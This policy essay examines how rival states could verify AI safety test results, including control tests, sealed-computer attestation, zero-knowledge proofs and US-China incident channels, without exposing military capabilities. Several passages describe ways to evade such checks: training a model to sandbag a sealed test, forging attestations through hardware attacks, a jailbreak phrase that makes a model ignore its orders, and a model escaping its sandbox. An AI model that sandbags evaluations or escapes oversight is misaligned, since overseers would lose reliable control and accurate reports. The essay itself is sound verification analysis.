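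When a state tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities, the result it has to share is often the same information it needs to keep secret. Suppose two states ban any model that can break into a defended military network more than half the time. To prove that it complies, each state's cyber command has to reveal its best model's score, which is also what the rival's generals most want to know. The command can hide how it trained the model and which tools it used, but it still has to disclose the score.

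The command's model could lose some of its value if the rival learned its score and strengthened its defenses in time, whereas a missile is just as destructive when the enemy knows how many there are. The contrast is not absolute, because a missile count is also military information.

A low score can also harm the state whose model is tested. If the model succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts, the state would comply with the ban but also reveal that it was weak, as Britain feared its empty warehouses would. The rival might also doubt the score, since a low one may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. It would then want to try its own methods on the model, so the state would have to expose more to prove that the model was weak.

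The overlap is smaller in a control test, where the state must reveal only enough capability to show that the model could have disobeyed. In a robustness test, the overlap depends on the result and is greatest when the safeguards failed.

### What a rival can find out for itself

A disclosure harms a state only to the extent that a rival learns something it would not otherwise have known. This added harm is small for many of the AI results that companies and governments publish.

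A rival can buy access to a released commercial model and test it, or download an open-weight model and test it in private, which the developer cannot prevent. American and British government testers did the latter with Kimi K3, whose developer had no say in which results they published. If American agencies are right that certain firms extracted huge amounts of output from American models, those firms could presumably have run a few evaluations too.

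Companies also announce much about their models' capabilities themselves. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an article naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible sources of new cyber risks. Classifying a statement that these models were good at hacking would not have kept that information from him.

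But outsiders cannot test a model without access to it. AI Frontiers argues that unreleased models are the ones foreign governments most want to steal, since a thief who waits for the release will always be months behind. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and did not plan to release it for months. A rival cannot buy access to a military model at all. Even when a model is released, the rival usually gets the version with safeguards, so it may underestimate what the reporting state's forces can do with the same system.

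Spies may fill some of this gap. AI Frontiers mentions a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in 2025. Publishing a score gives little away to a rival that already has this kind of access, but it may help a rival without it decide which company to break into first.

To see roughly how much difference this makes, suppose that the state loses 0.05 for every month that publishing a result lets the rival know it sooner. The losses stop when the rival could have found the result itself, or when a newer AI model has made it useless. As in the earlier fixed-cost model, results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the disclosure threshold is twice the total loss.

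| Model tested | Months of advance knowledge | Cost | Silent if states publish at once | Silent if they wait three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, and the rival needs a month to test it | 1 | 0.05 | 10% | None |
| Company model, six months from release | 6 | 0.30 | 60% | 30% |
| Military model, out of date in a year | 12 | 0.60 | 100% | 90% |

Delaying a result by three months removes the security risk for a released model but hardly reduces it for a military one. The example doesn't account for late results also being less reassuring.

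Fast progress affects the security risk of publishing test results in two opposing ways. When leads are short, a score is more useful to a government while it stays current, because it helps the government decide whether to hurry or change course, but it also goes out of date sooner. If open-weight models are about five months behind the best closed ones, as AISI estimated in one comparison, then a score from last year is weak evidence of who is ahead today. It may still be useful to a military planner if the armed forces take several years to replace their current model.

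### When governments close the door

A government can make its published results more revealing by restricting access to the models. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

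National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly covered the chips and tools used to build AI. Foreigners who cannot use a model cannot test it, so they have to rely on what its owner publishes.

The order is also an example of how officials treat a robustness finding. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from finding software flaws. The government considered this serious enough to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, but according to Anthropic, its letter gave no details and the company received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The officials may have feared a leak, or the evidence may have been weak, as Anthropic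 believed. Outsiders could not tell which, a common problem when findings are kept secret.

The episode also showed how integrated the technology had become. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it cut off Americans too. National Law Review advised companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for the two models. A state that tries to protect one dangerous capability in a general-purpose model has to interfere with all the model's other uses.

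### What officials expect to learn from talks

Former American officials have been open about the intelligence value of safety talks. In July 2026 Chow reported that several who had worked on China thought dialogue would serve American security even if it was only talk. Jeannette Chu, who wanted to learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, called it a form of "self-preservation". A Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to be careful about what to share in the talks, though they are not evidence of what the Trump administration intends, because she left her post in Beijing years ago and was speaking at a public event.

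American officials also use safety statements this way in practice. Chen's article warned that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and one US official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Officials in Washington read the warning as information about how worried Beijing was and therefore how much it might want a deal.

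The Chinese concerns on record are somewhat different. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the AFP news agency that China fears "security" may become a tool for restricting its technological development, as Gulf News reported. Chen's concern about espionage was mainly that foreign agencies would use AI to steal secrets and that Chinese users would type sensitive information into foreign models. Neither was discussing the risk that a safety test would reveal what a Chinese model can do.

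Sun's fear still implies that a Chinese laboratory could lose by publishing an excellent cyber score, even if American engineers learned nothing from it. Americans who favor tighter limits on chip exports could cite the score as a reason for them. This resembles Wagenhofer's model, in which a company stays silent because good news would provoke its competitor. A poor safety result could also be used against the laboratory, to argue that Chinese models are too dangerous to allow abroad.

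American developers publish long reports on their models, often with numbers, while Chinese developers publish more of the models themselves. According to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to watch a model during development. An American tester can therefore examine Kimi K3 itself, but has little way of knowing what its developer has not yet released. A Chinese analyst can read about unreleased American models when a company chooses to announce them.

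Each side would gain most from the results that the other has most reason to keep secret. Officials preparing for AI talks will presumably try to work out which side would learn more, as the CIA did for mutual inspections in 1951. Some exchanges are possible despite mutual distrust. Sun told The Straits Times that the two sides could set up an alert system for AI incidents without trusting each other first, as long as they acknowledged that they share vulnerabilities.

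### Which results are expensive to share?

The results most harmful to publish are those that a rival cannot get for itself and can act on immediately. The clearest example is an unrepaired flaw in a military model. The next is a precise score of what a model can do without safeguards, when the model is unreleased or built for the armed forces, especially if the test resembled a real target. A rival could learn from such a score how far behind it is, what to defend and what to steal.

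The tradeoff is mildest for results on open-weight models, which a rival can reproduce in a few days. Publishing results on a released commercial model gives away almost as little, as long as the rival can still use the model and the testers used the same version. Describing how a state tests models usually gives away little too, although a detailed test can save the rival months of work. The tradeoff is also mild for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects with China.

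Some safety results can be published without revealing much to a rival, but often this is because the rival already knows them, so they do not reassure it either. A Chinese general who is afraid of US Cyber Command will not feel safer after reading an evaluation of a chatbot that his own staff have already tested.

Results about control are the main exception. A rival cannot learn from a commercial model whether the command's own model stops when told to, so this result could change the rival's mind. If the command could show that its model obeyed on missions no harder than those released models can already handle, the rival would learn little about the limits of the model's ability, but it also wouldn't know how the model behaves on harder missions.

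## Can a state show that a model is safe without showing what it can do?

The easiest way for a state to reveal less is to publish whether a model passed a test, without its score. If two states banned models that break into a defended military network in more than half of their attempts, each would report only whether its best model was above or below that threshold.

A rival still learns a good deal from a report of "below". If it had thought every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, its average estimate would be 50%. A report that the model is below a 50% threshold would lower that estimate to 25%. With a 90% threshold, the estimate would fall only to 45%, but the agreement would then permit nearly every model. A stricter limit therefore reveals more about the states that comply with it. A government afraid of looking weak may refuse to give even a yes-or-no answer.

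A rival can also learn more by combining a state's answers. If the state answers questions about several thresholds, five well-chosen answers can narrow the model's score to a range about 3 percentage points wide. If the state reports every month, the rival also learns the month in which the model crossed the threshold.

The two states have to agree on the threshold before either runs the test. If a state chose its own threshold afterward, the rival would assume, like Grossman's customers, that "below 50%" meant only just below.

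Coarse reporting suits control results better. "The model broke its limits in fewer than 1% of trials" gives an upper bound on how often the model disobeys, rather than on its strength. The exact count would add little, because the cyber command's 3 violations in 1,000 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06% to 0.9%. But the rival still has to trust the command's report, and has fewer details to check for inconsistencies.

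### Letting a third party look

A neutral body could run the tests itself and announce only the verdicts. The rival would then have to trust the body's competence and honesty. The reporting state would have to trust every staff member to keep quiet about what they saw, and it would have reason to doubt that they would, because the CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

Many of UNSCOM's experts were on loan from governments that still employed them. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission in 1999, it made the inspectors UN employees. Under standard nuclear safeguards agreements, a state can also reject inspectors proposed by the International Atomic Energy Agency. These rules reduce the danger of spying, but an inspector employed by the UN may still spy for a government.

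The risk of admitting a spy grows with the size of the inspection team. If each inspector has a 5% chance of working for the rival, a team of three has a 14% chance of including a spy, and a team of ten has a 40% chance. A smaller team is safer, but it will probably find less.

An AI monitor would also find it hard to recruit, because few people know how to get the best performance out of a leading model, and many of them work for companies or governments in the countries that the monitor would inspect. An institute in a neutral country would have to hire from that group or accept less skill. The secret may also be very easy to carry away if it is only a phrase that makes the cyber command's model ignore its orders.

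### Instruments that see less

Governments have sometimes replaced human inspectors with an instrument that records only one agreed fact, such as the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, similarly limited what the aircraft could record. The observed country could examine the aircraft before takeoff to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, at agreed resolutions (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). It could also supply the aircraft itself.

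New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, limited deployed warheads. Inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile, but neither government wanted them to see the warheads' shape, so the host covered the warheads and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. Covers can also make warheads hard to count, as the US State Department complained in 2005 about some Russian covers used under an earlier treaty.

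Nobody had to prove that the objects under the covers were real warheads, since a state gained nothing by putting extra dummies on its missiles. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need that proof, because a state could dismantle dummies and keep the real ones. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

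Their idea can be explained with marbles. Suppose a host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, the host secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. This is evidence that the cups matched, but it doesn't reveal how many marbles they held. If the cups did not match, the host could prepare the buckets to compensate, but would have to guess which cup the inspector would pair with which bucket. A cheating host has a 50% chance of passing the test once and about a 0.1% chance of passing it ten times in a row.

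In the warhead version, neutrons replace the marbles. One object is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. The other is the one the host wants to dismantle. The host secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the image a genuine warhead produces. When neutrons pass through a matching warhead, the two images cancel and the inspector sees a blank. A fake would leave a visible pattern, so the host reveals information about the design only if it cheats.

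Glaser and colleagues tested this in computer simulations, and a group that included two of them later tried it on assemblies of metal cubes. The method still requires a genuine warhead for comparison and detectors that neither side has tampered with.

Checking whether two AI models are identical, the counterpart of comparing two warheads, is easy. A standard calculation called a hash turns a model's weights into a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from it. The cyber command could give its rival the fingerprint of the model it tested, and inspectors could later check that the model in use has the same one. This would make it harder for the command to test a safe model and deploy a different one.

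But nobody has an obedient model that both sides accept as a standard. The command has to show how its model behaves, so someone has to run it.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

Engineers are working on computers that could run such a test without showing either side the other's secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, surveyed the options for the RAND Corporation, drawing on 18 interviews with experts. One of these is a small "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides can physically secure. A control test in such a cluster might go as follows:

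1. The two states agree on the scoring program, the type of mission and the pass mark. Each keeps a fingerprint of the program.
2. They install the cluster in a room that neither can enter alone.
3. The command loads its model in encrypted form and gives the rival the model's fingerprint. The rival loads its missions in encrypted form, so that the command cannot train the model on them in advance.
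4. The chips record which software they are running and sign a statement of it, called an attestation. Each state releases its decryption key only if the attestation matches the agreed program.
5. The program runs the missions, counts the violations and releases a signed verdict of pass or fail, together with the model's fingerprint.
6. Both states watch technicians destroy the storage devices.

The program should release its verdict at a fixed time, because a capable model may finish sooner than a weak one. The amount of memory the model needs will also give the rival some idea of its size.

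Protected computing slows a model only slightly. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested it on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found a slowdown below 7% for most ordinary requests to a language model. Most of the money would probably go to guarding the room, examining the chips and checking the program line by line. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues described a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, inside protected hardware. They designed it for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other.

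These protections would be much harder to rely on between two governments. Manufacturers designed them mainly to stop malicious software, so that a customer can rent a computer without trusting the company that runs it, but a government could take the hardware apart. In October 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could use these keys to undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips as well. A military command that could do this in private could forge a passing result, so the room needs two locks to prevent either side from entering alone.

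If the cluster used Nvidia hardware, Chinese officials would also have to believe that American intelligence had not tampered with it. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach, and say that states may have to replace insecure chips. They outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they found, but many of the technologies these rely on do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attack. They expect that states could get around the technical checks until there is substantial progress.

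According to their survey, states would also need to check how each declared model was trained, account for the use of known data centers and look for hidden ones. Otherwise the command could submit one model to the sealed room and train another elsewhere. An engineer who built the real model would at least know if the command had submitted a different one. Baker and colleagues note that interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

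### Proof without trusted chips

Cryptography offers a way to avoid trusting the hardware. The command would publish its model's fingerprint, run the model on its own computers and produce a mathematical proof that that model gave the answers. The rival could check the proof without seeing the weights.

The difficulty is the amount of computing this takes. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove in under 15 minutes that one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters was computed correctly. Each pass covered about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words. If one attempt to take over a network used a million tokens, proving 20 attempts would take about 100 days at that speed. Leading models are also far larger than the one they tested. Proofs made 100 times faster would take about a day for a model of the same size, so computing time is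 not a permanent barrier, but it favors secure hardware for now.

Such a proof also covers only the model's own calculations. In a cyber test, the model acts on a simulated network and reacts to what happens there, so the rival would need separate evidence that the network was the agreed one and that the command had not made the test easier or harder.

### What the verdict still gives away

All of these methods reveal the verdict by design. The sealed computer can keep the weights, the missions and the exact score secret, but a pass in a capability test reveals as much as a coarse report does.

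A control test allows more secrecy, because a program can use a capability result without releasing it. Suppose the test has missions at ten levels of difficulty. The program first allows the model to take the forbidden shortcuts and records the highest level at which the model can find them. It then forbids the shortcuts, repeats the missions up to that level, and reports only whether the model obeyed at every level where it could disobey.

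The rival would learn that the model is obedient up to the limit of its ability, but not where that limit is. The states would have to require a minimum level of ability, because otherwise a model too weak to find any shortcuts would pass. The rival would then learn that the model had reached this minimum, which is still much less than it would learn from a full set of scores. This kind of result would also cover the harder missions, which the command would have to leave out of an ordinary published result.

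This works only if the model does its best when the program allows the shortcuts. The command could train its model to sandbag, or deliberately perform poorly on the test. The program would then stop at, say, level 3 and never check whether the model obeys at level 8. The signed verdict would be authentic but misleading. The states could also let the rival's experts load into the cluster their own methods for getting the model to do its best. But the rival could use any of these methods to smuggle in a program that makes the verdict depend on something else, such as whether the model has a particular weakness.

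A fixed test may also measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a state proves its model scores below some limit, someone still has to work out whether that limit addresses the danger the states were worried about.

If secure testing worked, a state's silence would be easier to interpret. In the fixed-cost example, a cost of 0.3 keeps 60% of states silent. If a sealed test reduced the cost to 0.05, only 10% would stay silent, and those would be the states with the worst results. Baker and colleagues mention that a verification system could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. That presumption would be much fairer to a state that had been offered a test that kept its secrets than it was to Iraq. But if the hardware were unreliable, an innocent state could have good reason to refuse, and presuming a violation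 would repeat the mistake made with Iraq.

### A promise not to use the answer

DiGiovanni and Clifton's model of conditional disclosure addresses the rival's behavior rather than the information disclosed. Each player chooses a commitment device, a rule that determines what it will do and reveal based on the other player's rule. The cyber command might commit to revealing its result only if the rival's rule prevents the rival from exploiting it. The command does not have to reveal anything until it knows that the rival's commitment is binding.

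Suppose that the command's state and its rival would each gain 1 if the rival could confirm that the model was obedient, but the evidence also exposes a weakness. If the rival exploited the weakness, it would gain another 3 and the command's state would lose 4. If the command disclosed the evidence, the rival would exploit the weakness and leave the command's state with −3, so the command stays silent and both sides get nothing. If the rival can first bind itself not to exploit the weakness, both sides get 1, so the rival gains by giving up that option.

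Governments have no such device. A treaty could forbid each side from exploiting the other's results, but many ways of exploiting a weakness are invisible. If a rival's defense ministry reorganized its networks, outsiders could not tell whether it was responding to the test or doing routine maintenance. If a violation gained a state 3 and had a one in five chance of being detected, the penalty would have to be more than 15 to deter it.

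The political uses of a result are easier to see, but a promise to avoid them may be just as hard to keep. A Chinese lab might want an assurance that the US government would not use the lab's test scores to justify tighter export controls. The Straits Times reported that the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. An administration that could not or would not hold off on new limits before a summit is unlikely to bind Congress or the next president to such an assurance.

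States can sometimes do without a binding promise if they trade information in small pieces. If the weakness could be divided into ten equal parts, the rival would gain only 0.3 by exploiting one of them, and would lose the chance of receiving the rest. States could share a list of incidents this way, but not a phrase that makes a model disobey, because the phrase can't be divided.

The sealed computer may be the closest thing governments have to DiGiovanni and Clifton's device. The rival's officials never learn the command's secrets, so the rival does not have to promise not to use them. The sealed computer would work only for results that a program can reduce to a verdict that is safe to share.

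### Sharing the test but not the result

States can also share safety work that contains no results about their own models. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive details about the weapons. The Soviets did not have to prove that they had installed the devices, because sharing the designs could make the United States safer and risked little even if the Soviets never used them.

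AI safety research cannot always be separated from work that improves a model or reveals sensitive information. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Tests for skills related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons can expose information about the weapons themselves. Bucknall and colleagues describe four dangers for a state that cooperates with a rival on such research: the work could make AI in general more dangerous, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or allow sabotage, such as a backdoor hidden in jointly built software.

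One comparison of four research areas found that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for rivals to cooperate on. It did not try to measure the benefits or identify the best area overall. Its conclusion does not extend easily to dangerous-capability evaluations, because a good test has to resemble what an attacker would do.

Scientists already do some of this without their governments. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, though most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. The American and Chinese governments have had much less contact. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

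### What Washington and Beijing agreed to share

The two governments returned to the subject in 2026. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, September 21, 2026) describes a proposed system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House fact sheet of September 25, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), announced only a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), was much the same. China's Commerce Ministry added that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would establish the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations. According to Global Times'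 *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry also said that the first session had already been held and that the next would be before the end of November. Putting economic officials in charge may make the talks less threatening, but it also makes the talks an unlikely place to discuss military test results.

"When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. The leading country does usually have more to lose from an equal exchange of results, but less from an exchange of testing practices, which Bessent said in November he expected.

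An incident alert also discloses information, and a state can decide not to send one. Before the November summit, it was unclear what would trigger an alert or who would handle it on each side. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

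The threshold matters because some alerts reveal more than others. If an American model breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, China may find the intrusion anyway, so an alert reveals little and might prevent a crisis. If the model escapes its sandbox but stays within its developer's network, China wouldn't know unless it was alerted. The alert would reveal to Chinese officials that the model could escape and that the safeguards had failed.

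If states regularly sent alerts about accidents, the lack of an alert would also be evidence that an intrusion was deliberate. Suppose that one intrusion in five is a deliberate attack, that attackers never send alerts, and that states report 90% of accidents. An intrusion without an alert then has a 71% chance of being deliberate. If states report only half of their accidents, the chance is 33%. In practice, however, an attacker can send a false alert. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not an attack. The most convincing evidence would be the model's instructions and the record of what it did, which a state would be very reluctant to hand over.

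The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 did not publicly resolve these questions. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that there were no details about what these would be or how they would apply. It is unclear whether the dialogue session due by the end of November took place, or whether the two sides have exchanged any testing practices.

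Even the understanding about human control of military AI is vague. The Straits Times quoted Bessent as saying, in the same interview, both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The second version would leave AI free to make many smaller decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A sealed test can't check compliance until the two governments agree on what human control means.

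Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, though he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported.

### Which remedy eases which requirement?

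A remedy can make an agreement possible by helping inspections reveal less, which eases the security requirement, or catch more cheating, which eases the transparency requirement. In the severe case from Coe and Vaynman's game, a deal needed openness of at least 0.6, but the monitor would exploit anything above 0.4. An information barrier that halved what the monitor learned by accident would raise the upper limit to about 0.8, making a deal possible. Better tests that caught as much cheating at 0.4 as inspectors now catch at 0.6 would make a deal just possible without any extra secrecy.

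The table ranks the remedies by how much they could help with both requirements if they worked as intended.

| Remedy | Does it make monitoring less revealing? | Does it make cheating easier to catch? | Whom must the states trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed testing | Yes, except for the verdict | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Chip makers and the people who check the program |
| Third-party monitors | Partly | Yes | Every inspector |
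| Conditional disclosure | Yes, if the promise is binding | Only by making states more willing to open up | The rival |
| Coarse reporting | Partly | No | The reporting state's own testers |
| Shared methods | No | Indirectly, by improving the tests | Hardly anyone |

A government that had to choose today would rank these options differently. Sealed testing is too immature for an important agreement to rely on, and there is no way to enforce conditional disclosure. Third-party monitors could start soonest, but a military command would probably admit them only to test a model it did not mind exposing. Coarse reporting is useful mostly alongside one of the other options, because it limits how much of the results is announced without making them more believable.

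Shared test methods don't prove anything about a particular model, but two states must agree on a test before they can load it into a sealed computer or give it to a neutral inspector. They would have to decide what counts as disobedience, how hard the missions should be and how many violations are too many. They can argue about this using open-weight models that both already have, without either side revealing anything about its own models.
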